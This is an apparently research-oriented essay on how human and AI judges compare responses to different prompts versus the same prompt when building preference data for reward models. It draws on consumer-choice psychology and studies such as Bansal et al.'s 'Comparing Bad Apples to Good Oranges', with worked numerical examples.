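A carry-over like this would matter for training data that mixes cross-task and same-prompt comparisons, because the same-prompt ones would do less to counteract a bonus for length. A judge who has spent an hour comparing summaries with recipes might keep giving extra weight to length when comparing two summaries. Developers could guard against this by giving the two kinds of comparison to different people, or check for it by comparing the same judge's choices before and after a cross-task session.

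### Why matching differences stand out

Structural alignment, a theory from psychologists who study similarity, would explain the influence of shared features. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) apply it to decisions in *Comparison and choice*. To compare two things, people first work out which parts and attributes of one correspond to which in the other. They then pay most attention to alignable differences, which are different values on a dimension that both things have. A nonalignable difference is a property of one thing that has no counterpart in the other.

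Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, illustrate alignable and nonalignable differences with dogs and cats. Barking versus meowing is an alignable difference because both animals make a noise, while fetching is a nonalignable difference because only dogs do it. In an earlier experiment, people listed more alignable differences for pairs of similar words and more nonalignable ones for pairs of dissimilar words. A judge should therefore find fewer alignable differences between two texts written for different tasks than between two written for the same task.

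Markman and Medin showed in 1995 that people justify their choices between video games with more alignable than nonalignable differences. Lindemann and Markman tested whether this would still happen when the nonalignable information was important. Students read short paragraphs about two imaginary colleges and chose which one a younger sibling should apply to. Two topics appeared in both paragraphs, and each paragraph also covered one topic that the other did not. Each fact had a counterpart in the other paragraph in some versions of the materials but not in others.

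Over four pairs of colleges, the 32 students who typed a justification mentioned an average of 2.9 alignable differences and 1.8 nonalignable ones. The 24 who thought aloud mentioned an average of 6.0 and 3.7. They mentioned alignable differences on less important topics 2.9 times on average, but nonalignable differences on more important topics only 1.6 times. One student chose between two colleges without mentioning either that one had an excellent academic reputation or that the other put a strong emphasis on teaching.

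Some of this gap may come from repetition, because students read about each alignable topic in both paragraphs and each nonalignable topic in only one. The difference in importance was also modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from 2.7 to 3.6 for the less important topics and from 3.8 to 4.4 for the more important ones. Lindemann and Markman deliberately analysed what students mentioned, not which college they chose.

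Sixty other students rated how positive each statement about a college was, either alongside its counterpart or on its own. For the 12 topics on which students clearly preferred one statement, the favourable statement scored 2.2 points higher than the neutral one on a seven-point scale when students saw both, but only 1.1 points higher when they saw just one. A student can tell that one college has better housing than another, but may find it hard to say how good a single housing policy is.

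Experts may depend less on features that both options share. Lindemann and Markman cite a 1992 study in which people who knew a lot about bicycles were more likely than people who knew less to take missing information into account. Johnson found no effect of knowledge on how abstract people's criteria were, but knowledge could still affect how much they depend on shared features.

Medin and colleagues conclude from research on similarity and choice that people tend to compare things at the most concrete level possible, and turn to abstract assessments only when the options do not match on particular dimensions. For a summary and a recipe, the most concrete level might be length, and a judge who stopped there would not consider which text was more useful. However, the people in Corfman's survey often used abstract criteria even when concrete ones were available.

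### Whether unlikeness itself adds weight

These experiments show that people favour shared features, but not that they favour them more when the options are less alike. In *Use of Alignable and Nonalignable Attributes in Decision Making*, Xie, Mattila and Kerstetter tested whether dissimilarity has this effect by keeping the attributes fixed and changing only how different the options seemed. They asked 86 students to choose between two brands of popcorn for a party. Popcorn P was better on the shared attributes, and popcorn Q was better on attributes listed for only one brand. Half of the students read that one company made both brands, and the other half read that two different companies made them.

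When the companies were different, 51 per cent of students preferred P, compared with 24 per cent when the company was the same. Xie and colleagues suggest that people feel uncertain when choosing between unlike options, and reduce that uncertainty by relying on what they can compare. When the options seem alike, people look for differences instead.

In the second study, 58 students chose between two hotels that had either 12 features in common or only two. The hotel that was better on the unshared features won 33 per cent of choices when the hotels shared 12 features and 20 per cent when they shared two. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. So the only clear evidence that dissimilarity itself makes people give shared features more weight is the result about popcorn.

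Xie and colleagues also cite a finding that complicates the hypothesis about cross-task comparisons. In 2005, Malkoc, Zauberman and Ulu found that people think more abstractly when they choose for the distant future than for the near future, and therefore rely more on nonalignable attributes. If unlike texts also make judges think more abstractly, as Johnson's results suggest, abstract thinking might reduce the influence of length on their choices instead of causing it. Using abstract criteria and comparing shared features would then be competing ways to make the same difficult choice.

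### Judging together and judging singly

How much weight people give a feature also depends on whether they compare options or evaluate each one separately. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, contrasted people's direct choices between brands with tasks such as rating how likely they were to buy each brand. Attributes that are precise and easy to compare, such as price, counted for more in the direct choices, while attributes that are harder to compare but more informative on their own, such as brand name, counted for more in the separate ratings. Preferences therefore reversed systematically between the two kinds of task, so people could choose a cheaper product over a better-known brand but rate the better-known brand higher.

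Length, like price, is usually easy to compare, since a judge can see which of two texts is longer. The depth of an explanation is more like a brand name, because a judge can appreciate it in one text but may struggle to say which of two texts has more. If the parallel holds, judges would give length more weight in any side-by-side comparison than in separate ratings. That includes comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and reward models trained on such comparisons do tend to favour longer answers.

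Nowlis and Simonson's result alone is not a reason to expect cross-task comparisons to be worse than same-prompt ones. The reason would have to be that dissimilar texts share little besides length. A judge comparing two summaries can also compare their coverage, so length gets no extra weight from being a shared feature.

Direct comparison can also favour the less superficially attractive option. *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* describes experiments and field studies on choices between pleasurable and useful options. People tended to rate the pleasurable option more highly when they saw each one alone, but to choose the useful one when they saw both. The proposed explanation is that people feel a need to justify choosing pleasure. A judge might likewise rate a charming recipe above a plain but useful summary when seeing each alone, yet choose the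 summary when seeing both.

Asking for separate ratings may not stop people from comparing the options. Kivetz and Simonson had some people rate each option individually, with both options on the same page. They tentatively found that people still gave extra weight to the shared attribute, though perhaps less than when they had to choose.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a judge compares a summary with a recipe. The summary scores 8 out of 10 for how well it covers the article, and the recipe scores 6 for how well its method would work. These qualities are specific to each task, but both texts can also be scored on polish, where the summary gets 5 and the recipe gets 9. If the judge normally gives task quality a weight of 0.8 and polish a weight of 0.2, the summary wins. If the comparison raises the weight on polish to 0.5, the recipe wins.

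| | Task quality | Polish | Total with polish at 0.2 | Total with polish at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Recipe | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The choice reverses once the weight on polish passes one-third. If we treat these totals as Bradley-Terry scores, the probability that the judge prefers the summary falls from 69 to 27 per cent. More random error could not cause this reversal, because doubling the spread of the error would lower the probability only from 69 to 60 per cent, and no amount of error would lower it below 50.

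A reward model that applied the weight of 0.5 to every answer would also misrank summaries of the same article. A summary with a task quality of 6 and a polish of 9 would score 7.5 and beat the better summary.

### From listed attributes to whole texts

In all of these experiments, people chose between things of the same kind, such as two yogurts or two colleges. The researchers made the descriptions differ in what they covered. Xie and colleagues came closest to varying how dissimilar the options themselves were, by naming two popcorn companies.

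A missing value is also different from an attribute that doesn't apply. Health club C has a fee, and someone who doesn't know it may reasonably worry that it is high. Coverage of a news article doesn't apply to a recipe, so there is no unknown value to worry about. The habit of interpreting gaps to suit a tentative preference may therefore not carry over to comparisons across tasks, even if the attraction of an easy comparison does.

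The experiments also gave people the attributes directly, often as numbers. Someone comparing two texts isn't told their lengths, and may not notice a difference in length unless it is large. Lindemann and Markman's paragraphs were closer to ordinary reading, but each fact still had its own sentence. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, tested how the format of attribute values affects attention and choice in two online experiments with 954 adults. They argue that some effects of context on choice are hard to reproduce partly because they depend on how researchers present the options. An effect measured with tables of attributes could be larger or smaller when people read whole texts.

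Not all the features that texts share are shallow. A summary and a recipe can both be judged on accuracy and on whether they do what the user asked. Kivetz and Simonson point out that the distinction between shared and unique attributes is a matter of degree, because both options can have a value on an attribute even when that value is vague or hard to find out. Accuracy is one such attribute, since a judge has to check facts to assess it. A judge with ten minutes and a search engine could compare the two texts on accuracy, but a judge with thirty seconds would find it much easier to compare them on length.

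## Experiments that give judges a criterion in advance

The students in Johnson's experiments had to find their own basis for comparing a bicycle with a washer. If unlike options are hard to compare because of this search, giving people a criterion should make the choice more like an ordinary one. Bettman and Sujan (1987), in *Effects of Framing on Evaluation of Comparable and Noncomparable Alternatives*, tested this by priming people with criteria for choosing between products. Priming brings an idea to mind before a task so that it is more likely to influence what people do next.

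### Expert and novice consumers

The primed criterion changed how both novices and experts evaluated noncomparable products, but it changed only novices' evaluations of comparable ones. Having a criterion ready also made people's thoughts about noncomparable products more like those typical of comparable products. These findings support the argument that the two kinds of choice may differ mainly in whether people have a criterion ready.

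In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Category Accessibility on Decision Making Processes* (Hults, 1989), novices rated the primed attribute as more important, looked more often at the option that was strong on it, and chose that option more often. Experts resisted the priming, which Hults attributes to their well-developed knowledge of how to choose between the alternatives.

Knowledge of what makes something good usually covers one kind of thing. Someone who cooks and programs may know what makes a recipe good and what makes a program good, yet have no settled way to choose between the two. Hiring experts may therefore keep a suggested criterion from swaying comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but not comparisons between responses to different tasks.

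Later evidence about experts is less consistent. Hults primed people before they chose between personal computers, and expected the prime to have the most effect on those who knew little about computers. It instead had more effect on the choices of those who knew more, although the test of knowledge was unreliable. In *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, Mandel and Eric Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote up the 1984 experiments) changed the background pictures and colours of a web page, and this affected the product choices of both experts and novices. Novices chose differently because they looked up different information, but experts' choices shifted without a change in what they looked up.

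Bettman and Sujan's result suggests that a developer could make cross-task comparisons easier by changing the instructions. But the primed criterion also changed which product people preferred. Giving judges a criterion can make them agree on what they are measuring, but the developer still has to choose the right criterion.

### Whether abstract thinking makes options seem more alike

Johnson's results suggest that dissimilar options lead people to think more abstractly. Abstract thinking can also change how similar the options seem, as Xu, Jiang and Dhar (2013) showed in *Mental Representation and Perceived Similarity* with choices from large and small assortments.

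In the first experiment, 107 students in China began with a word task. Some named the category that each of 16 things belonged to, such as transport for a car, which encourages abstract thinking. Others gave examples of each thing, which encourages concrete thinking. The students then went to another room and chose a bag of preserved plums from either five or 20 varieties. Among those who saw 20, the abstract thinkers gave the plums an average similarity rating of 6.68 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.69 for the concrete thinkers. The abstract thinkers also found the choice easier, rating its difficulty at 3.04 on average, compared with 5.23.

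In another experiment, 91 students wrote about either why they drank coffee, to prompt abstract thinking, or how they drank it, to prompt concrete thinking. They then chose a coffee. With 20 coffees to choose from, 61 per cent of the concrete thinkers described weighing attributes against each other, compared with 23 per cent of the abstract thinkers. The rest used simpler rules, such as choosing mainly by flavour. Xu and colleagues argue that abstract thinkers see the options as interchangeable ways to reach the same goal, and so have fewer trade-offs to make.

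Given these results, researchers could mistake an effect of abstract thinking for its cause. If judges rated the similarity of two texts after choosing between them, those who thought abstractly might rate the texts as more alike, which would hide or reverse the relationship that Johnson reported. Johnson's experiments avoid this problem because five other people had rated the products' similarity beforehand. Different options probably lead people to think abstractly and, as a result, to see the options as less different.

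The second of these influences may be small for a choice between two texts. When the students had only five coffees to choose from, perceived similarity was 5.39 for abstract thinkers and 5.17 for concrete thinkers, and about a quarter of each group described trade-offs. All the options were also of one type, so the experiments don't show whether abstract thinking makes a poem seem more like a program.

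Difficulty is another possible cause of abstract thinking. *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal* reports that people think more abstractly when information is hard to process. Judges might think abstractly about a summary and a recipe because the comparison is hard, and they might do the same with two dense legal answers to one prompt. If so, a supplied criterion could reduce abstract thinking just by making the task easier.

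How hard a choice feels depends on the chooser's frame of mind. *Comparing Apples-to-Apples or Apples-to-Oranges* (Cho, Khan and Dhar, 2013) describes an experiment in which some people chose between two chess sets and others between a chess set and a cheese platter. They were choosing how to spend a $50 gift card, according to a report for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky, 2013). Among people choosing for themselves, those offered the two chess sets found the choice easier. Among people choosing for an acquaintance, which encourages abstract thinking, those offered the chess set and the cheese platter found it easier.

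Cho and colleagues attribute this to how well the criterion fits the options. It is hard to say which of two chess sets someone would enjoy more, but easy to say which has the better wood. Enjoyment is a better criterion for comparing a chess set with a cheese platter, because both offer it. An abstract criterion such as enjoyment could therefore help with cross-task comparisons but hinder same-prompt ones, so a developer who collects both may need two sets of instructions. People who judge AI answers often judge replies to someone else's request, so they may already be in the position of choosing for an acquaintance.

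### What abstract thinking does to the pull of shallow features

People do not necessarily choose better when the choice is easier. The hypothesis about cross-task comparisons also depends on judges who compare options abstractly giving more weight to features such as length and fluency, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting.

*When Does Feeling of Fluency Matter?* found that abstract thinking can weaken the effect of fluency (how easy something is to take in). In the first study, 71 students did a word task like the one used before the choice of plums, then read either a clear or a blurry advertisement for chocolate. The concrete thinkers rated the chocolate at 5.83 out of 7 after the clear advertisement and 4.42 after the blurry one. The abstract thinkers rated it at 4.77 after the clear advertisement and 5.38 after the blurry one, but this difference was not statistically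 significant. The paper's explanation is that abstract thinking helps people separate what matters to a decision from what is incidental.

Instructions could undo this protection. When the experimenters told students to focus on their instinctive feelings about the chocolate, the abstract thinkers liked it more after the clear advertisement (5.27 versus 4.12), while the concrete thinkers showed no such preference. A developer who asked for quick gut reactions to a summary and a recipe might therefore introduce the bias that abstract thinking would otherwise reduce.

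Length may not affect judges the way fluency does. In another study from the same work, 96 students listed either two or eight reasons to donate to polar bear protection, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give. Abstract thinkers gave an average of $5.27 after listing eight reasons and $3.26 after listing two. Concrete thinkers gave $3.68 after eight and $5.56 after two, apparently because eight reasons were hard to think of. The students wrote the reasons themselves, so the task was very different from judging an AI model's answer. Still, a judge who is thinking abstractly might resist polished prose but be impressed by the number of points in a long answer.

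Ulkumen, Chakravarti and Morwitz (2010), in *Categories Create Mind-Sets*, found that people who had earlier seen broad categories based later, unrelated decisions on fewer pieces of information, typically those that their surroundings made salient. People who had seen narrow categories used both salient and less salient information, without any extra effort. Broad categories are not the same as abstract criteria, but a judge who spends a day on summaries, recipes and programs might sort them broadly and then rely on length, which is usually among the most salient features of a text.

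Such habits of thought can persist after the task that prompted them. *Unstuck from the concrete (2010)* reports five studies of choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. An earlier decision that put people in an abstract or concrete frame of mind affected how impatient they were in the later choices, even when the two decisions were unrelated. People thought concretely by default. When the later choice was itself more abstract, the earlier decision had no effect.

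If the same pattern holds for judging texts, carry-over would occur mainly in one direction. A judge who spent the morning on cross-task comparisons could think more abstractly about two summaries in the afternoon. Comparing summaries first would have little effect on cross-task comparisons, because they already call for abstract thinking. Kivetz and Simonson found that the weight people gave a shared attribute carried over to later choices. A general frame of mind could also carry over, and it might increase or reduce the weight judges give to shallow features.

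### Better in what respect?

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a more general reason to supply a criterion. In her account, one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. Two things are comparable in that respect if some positive relation, such as "better than" or "as good as", holds between them.

Chang distinguishes comparability from commensurability, which requires a common scale of measurement. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. The policy and the merciful act are comparable in that respect, even if justice and mercy are incommensurable.

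By this standard, "Which is better, the summary or the recipe?" is an incomplete question, and each judge may complete it differently. Two summaries of one article are easier to compare because the prompt supplies much of the covering consideration, namely how well each text summarises the article. This fits Bettman and Sujan's conclusion that comparable options are easier to choose between because people already have a criterion for them.

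A covering consideration need not produce a ranking, however. Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a summary and a recipe are on a par in usefulness, and someone corrects a small error in the summary. The summary is now better than it was, but not necessarily better than the recipe. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. If the two scores start equal and the correction adds 0.1 to the summary's score, the model gives the summary a 52.5 per cent chance of being preferred. The mismatch is small here, but it is larger when a bigger improvement still leaves the texts on a par.

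One proposal based on Chang's work is to ask judges which response benefits humanity more. It is meant to replace separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose scores a developer must combine. It works well when someone asks for instructions to build a bomb, for example, because a refusal plainly benefits humanity more than a helpful answer.

Asking which option does more for humanity is much less useful when comparing a summary with a soup recipe. Neither text does much for humanity, so the judge has to construct a rating from other features, which on Johnson's account could be shallow proxies. Two summaries of one article would probably also be harder to compare by this criterion than by accuracy, just as enjoyment is a poor criterion for choosing between chess sets.

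The question may also lead judges to compare the importance of the subjects instead of the quality of the answers. For example, they may well say that a mediocre answer about a heart attack benefits humanity more than an excellent birthday poem. A reward model could learn this as a high offset for medical prompts. A developer who used the model to select the best answers from a mixed pool would then keep mediocre medical answers and discard excellent poems.

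"Which answer does more of what its user asked for?" is also an abstract criterion, but it is based on each answer's own prompt and gives no answer an advantage because of its subject. Judges would still need separate guidance on how to rate each text, including what a good poem or a good medical answer looks like.

### Guidelines for an AI judge

Detailed guidelines are the obvious way to give judges a criterion. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of asking an AI model to judge answers, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs constant. The judge, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored four answers to each prompt. The researchers built preference pairs from the scores, trained a smaller language model on them by direct preference optimization, and tested that model on five benchmarks.

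| How the AI judge scored the answers | Average benchmark score after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One answer at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two at a time, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two at a time, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two at a time, with explanations | 41.75 |
| Two at a time, general guidelines and explanations | 41.23 |
| Two at a time, detailed guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

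General guidelines made almost no difference, and replacing them with detailed ones lowered the average by 0.9 points. He and colleagues suggest that the checklists narrowed what the judge took into account. Other language models wrote the detailed guidelines for each task, so the result may reflect the guidelines' quality more than their level of detail.

The loss also varied by benchmark. Scores fell on MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where AI judges mark open-ended answers. They were almost unchanged on a set of reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, and rose from 22.9 to 23.8 on LiveBench, which checks answers against known solutions. AI judges often prefer longer answers, so part of the loss could come from a change in style. He and colleagues did not measure their judge's bias toward length or fluency under each set of instructions, which would be needed to test the hypothesis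 about shallow proxies.

Every pair also consisted of answers to the same prompt. A capable judge may already have good criteria for such pairs, as Bettman and Sujan's experts did for comparable products, in which case extra guidance would add little. The same guidance could help more when judges compare answers to different tasks. *AIR* is a reason not to assume that more detailed criteria always improve a dataset, but it doesn't show how they would affect a comparison between a summary and a recipe.

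### Training people to judge by a rule

Human judges can learn to follow a criterion closely. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by showing people two clips of a vehicle moving around a simple map and asking which they preferred. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes training on comparisons.) The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

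The researchers wanted people to judge by a specific rule. One rule, partial return, adds up the points earned during the clip, and another, regret, measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose one clip shows three moves directly away from the goal that collect two coins, and the other shows three moves straight towards it with no coins. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so the first clip wins. But the vehicle in the first clip needs three extra moves to return to where it started, so compared with driving straight to the goal, it has lost six points and gained two. Its regret is 4 and the second clip's is 0, so the second clip wins by regret.

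Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's judgments follow a chosen rule more closely. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, and so did training them to follow the rule. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings. When trained people moved to a new domain, their choices no longer conformed to one of the rules, possibly because the task was too tiring.

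That failure is a concern for cross-task judging, where every comparison may involve a new combination of domains. The vehicle task also had a known scoring system, so the researchers could calculate what each rule implied, whereas nobody can calculate the true usefulness of a recipe and show it to a judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and that their judgements vary. Training judges would probably work better with a narrower question and worked examples for several kinds of task.

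### One rubric for every prompt

Some developers now give judges rubrics, which are lists of requirements for scoring each answer. A rubric can apply to one task or to all of them. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes building a rubric of 25 criteria for every prompt, with a method much like the one Johnson's students used to look for a common criterion.

The researchers began with 70 same-prompt comparisons. An AI model wrote a rubric for each, and a second model had to use the rubric to identify the winning answer without being given the result. This produced 68 usable rubrics, which the researchers cut to 29 by removing those that added little new. An AI model generalised these into 25 criteria under five headings: accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. Two AI models then scored 20,000 answers under these headings,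 and the reward model learned to predict the scores. Its final score is the unweighted average of its five predictions.

The approach works well for ranking answers to one prompt. On xf-edu-preference, a set of human preferences, the larger version agreed with people 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the best similar-sized competitor. Unlike a single overall score, separate scores can also show why an answer did well.

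Equal weights could still reward the wrong answer. In this invented example, two programs respond to the same request:

| | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, barely explained | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Faulty program, explained at length | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, the faulty program wins. If accuracy had a weight of 0.6 and each of the other headings 0.1, the correct program would win by 4.2 to 2.9. A good judge might also mark down the coverage of a program that doesn't work, so the example shows that equal weights can produce this result, not how often they do.

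A developer who uses a generic rubric writes generic criteria into the scoring of every comparison, including those between responses to the same prompt. The shift towards generic criteria then no longer depends on how judges react to unlike texts. Clarity and coverage are real qualities, but an AI judge may rate them partly by headings, smooth sentences or length. The rubric's effect on response length is hard to predict, because it rewards conciseness under clarity and depth under coverage.

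Rubrics can instead vary with the task. Wang and colleagues describe ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that adjusts the weights on 19 attributes to suit the prompt, and Rubrics as Rewards, a method that writes criteria for each task. A rubric for a program could check whether it runs, and one for a recipe whether the cooking times are right. Judges could then rate each text with the criteria for its own task, and compare the two on how fully each does what its user asked. This would address both of the difficulties Johnson identified, which are finding an attribute that fits both options and deciding how each rates on it.

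Rubrics for different tasks would still need to be equally strict. Otherwise, a recipe that meets nine of ten easy requirements would beat a summary that meets seven of ten hard ones, even if the summary were better. The prompt offset would then come from whoever wrote the rubrics.

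## The study in which people compared answers to different questions

One way to compare a summary with a recipe is to ask which does more of what its own user requested. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) asked people and ChatGPT nearly this question in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, the closest known human evidence on comparisons between responses to different prompts. They examined whether people can make such choices and whether a language model learns anything useful from them.

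### The task

The study used two collections of prompts. In one, every prompt asked for a summary of a Reddit post. The other contained open-ended questions for an assistant, such as how to attract hummingbirds to a yard or which coffee bean suits a morning roast. Each prompt came with two answers.

In the same-prompt comparisons, judges chose between those two answers. For the cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers picked one of the two at random and paired it with an answer to another prompt from the same collection. Judges therefore compared summaries only with summaries and advice only with advice.

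Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair and could call the answers equal. The researchers collected 2,000 human comparisons and about 50,000 from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They asked ChatGPT about every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time. ChatGPT's ties therefore don't mean the same thing as a person's judgment that neither answer was clearly better.

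The human judges seem to have worked fast. The researchers spent $720 on their judgements and paid more than $18 an hour, which buys less than 40 hours of work. That is at most 72 seconds per comparison, or 36 seconds per person if two people judged every pair. In that time, a judge carefully comparing summaries of two different posts would have had to read both posts and both summaries.

### How often judges agreed

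| Agreement between | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Two people, dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| People and ChatGPT, summaries | 63% | 60% |
| People and ChatGPT, dialogue | 72% | 71% |

People agreed less when the prompts differed, clearly for summaries but only slightly for dialogue. If the 2,000 comparisons were split evenly among the four human groups, each difference would have a standard error of about three points. The drop for summaries is a little over twice that, and the drop for dialogue could easily be chance.

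The published text gives an average of 68 per cent for people's cross-prompt agreement, but the two figures in its table average 65.4. The 68 is probably left over from the paper's first version, from March 2024, in which Bansal and colleagues reported 74.8 per cent for cross-prompt dialogue. That figure would make the average 68.4. In that version, people agreed more across prompts than within them on dialogue, so it is uncertain which kind of dialogue comparison produces more agreement.

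According to the paper's first version, a pair of judges got full credit for making the same choice and half credit if only one of them chose "equal". Two people choosing at random among the three options would therefore score 56 per cent, and two people who guessed without ever using "equal" would score 50. Agreement on summaries was thus 13 to 19 points above chance with one prompt, but only 6 to 12 points above it with two. If people used "equal" about as often in both formats, mixing the prompts removed between a third and a half of the agreement above chance.

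Agreement of around 70 per cent is ordinary for same-prompt comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared two reports on the same query agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. People don't always agree with themselves either. In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 same-prompt comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68 per cent of them.

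Lower agreement may arise even when people share a view of which answer is better, because they differ over how much better it must be before they choose it rather than call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same pairs of answers, and in 63 per cent of the pairs on which they disagreed, one person called a tie while another chose an answer. Bansal and colleagues do not separate this kind of disagreement from cases in which people prefer opposite answers.

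Agreement fell more for summaries, where both prompts asked for the same kind of work, than for dialogue, where the questions were more varied. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dissimilarity were the main cause of disagreement. One possible reason is that a second prompt adds a whole Reddit post to read in the summary task, but only a short question in the dialogue task. Another is that some of the dialogue answers were nonsense, which is easy to reject whatever it is paired with.

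The difficulty of the prompts may also matter, a problem educational researchers have studied with exams and essays. *Does comparative judgement of scripts*, from Cambridge Assessment, reports a recurring concern that examiners can't fully allow for how demanding the questions were when judging candidates' work. Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024), in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, examined comparisons of second-language essays written to different prompts and found that earlier research gave little indication of when such comparisons are most useful. A judge who didn't allow for difficulty would favour a correct answer to an easy question over a good attempt at a hard one. A reward model could learn this bias as a higher offset for easy prompts.

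### Choosing between two winners or two losers

Same-prompt comparisons cannot rank two answers to different prompts if both won or both lost their own comparisons. In one of the study's examples, someone asked why a dog without fleas was scratching so much, and the losing answer suggested dry skin and a bath. Someone else asked for chili recipes, and the losing answer said it had no experience of cooking. When a person compared these two answers, the one about the dog won because it at least answered the question it was asked.

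The researchers counted how often judges made a definite choice in such pairs, and got an average of 71 per cent. They then looked at mixed pairs, in which one answer had won on its own prompt and the other had lost. The first version of the paper gives the results separately for people and ChatGPT:

| | Two winners or two losers: definite choice | Mixed pair: earlier winner preferred | Mixed pair: earlier loser preferred | Mixed pair: tie |
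|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, people | 73.8% | 41.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Summaries, ChatGPT | 63.7% | 53.3% | 14.3% | 30.4% |
| Dialogue, people | 77.9% | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Dialogue, ChatGPT | 68.5% | 54.5% | 17.6% | 27.8% |

Bansal and colleagues take the 71 per cent as a sign that cross-prompt comparisons reveal real preferences that same-prompt ones miss. That is plausible, but people can make a definite choice without having a good reason for it. The researchers combined each pair of human judgements into a single label. If one person chose "equal" and the other picked an answer, that answer became the label. Only two "equal" votes or two opposite picks counted as a tie. If they used the same rule here, two people choosing at random among the three options would have produced a definite result in 67 per cent of pairs. The observed 74 and 78 per cent are not much higher.

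The human percentages may also be based on few pairs. This part of the study used about 1,000 human annotations, and the researchers don't give the number of pairs in each group. Percentages of 57.1, 21.4 and 21.4 would fit a group of only 14 pairs, split 8, 3 and 3, so the smaller differences between the rows for people may be due to chance.

### Why a reversal need not be a contradiction

In the mixed pairs, the earlier winner failed to win about 48 per cent of the time, averaged over people and ChatGPT. The earlier loser won 19 per cent of the time, and the judges called a tie 28 per cent of the time (according to the text) or 29 per cent (according to the table). The result surprised the researchers, who concluded that judges' preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

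A judge with perfectly stable standards would also produce reversals. Suppose the two answers about the dog deserve 9 and 7 out of 10, and the two about chili deserve 5 and 3. Within each prompt, the judge would choose the 9 over the 7 and the 5 over the 3. Across prompts, the judge would choose the 7 over the 5. The study would count this as a reversal because an answer that lost on its own prompt beat one that won, even though all three choices follow from the same four scores.

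If all four answers come from the same range of quality, a judge who never makes a mistake would prefer the earlier loser to the earlier winner in one mixed pair in six, or 17 per cent. This happens only when both answers to the loser's prompt are better than both answers to the other prompt. The two best answers could be any two of the four, which gives six equally likely possibilities, and in only one of them are both answers to the loser's prompt. The share is higher if some prompts tend to get better answers than others.

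With ties left out, people chose the earlier loser in 35 per cent of comparisons between summaries and 27 per cent of comparisons between dialogue answers. Both figures are above 17 per cent, but the excess could come from ordinary mistakes, differences between prompts, or a criterion shift, in which people change their standards when the prompts change. The reversal rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so they aren't evidence of a criterion shift.

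A real contradiction requires a circle, like the one Kivetz and Simonson found with health clubs. For example, judges might prefer dog answer A to dog answer B, B to chili answer C, C to chili answer D, and D to A. No set of scores would fit all four choices. The study could not detect such a circle because it used only one answer to each prompt in the cross-prompt comparisons. Detecting one would require judges to compare both answers to one prompt with both answers to another.

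### The reasons judges gave

The researchers asked some judges to explain their choices, and the published paper gives six cross-prompt examples. The table shows which answer won, which lost and why. The last column gives the answers' lengths where the paper prints the full text.

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Reason, in paraphrase | Words, preferred and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a scratching dog | Reply about chili recipes | It answered the question, and the other gave no accurate answer | 19 and 28 |
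| Advice on burning paper in a fireplace | Uses for garlic | It was a good, correct answer, and the other only listed some facts | – |
| Advice on getting children to nap | Where ice cream was invented | It was correct and easy to read and follow | – |
| Summary about a fiancé who gives no gifts | Summary about an atheist and a devout Christian | It gave a fuller picture of the writer's feelings | 40 and 17 |
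| Summary about water damage in a rented house | Summary about proposing to a co-worker | It covered the main points much better | 37 and 20 |
| Summary about a husband's emotional affair | Summary about a pizza customer | It was factually more accurate | 19 and 26 |

Most of these reasons are general, since any text can be accurate, complete or easy to follow. But the reasons for same-prompt choices were often just as general. One person preferred a summary because it was direct and easier to read, and another because it was more complete. Some same-prompt reasons were more specific. When the chili reply was compared with another reply to the same prompt, the judge who rejected it pointed out that it claimed to be unable to help and then claimed to have been programmed to answer cooking questions. In the cross-prompt comparison, the only complaint was that it didn't give an accurate answer.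 Johnson's results would predict this kind of shift, but this is only one example.

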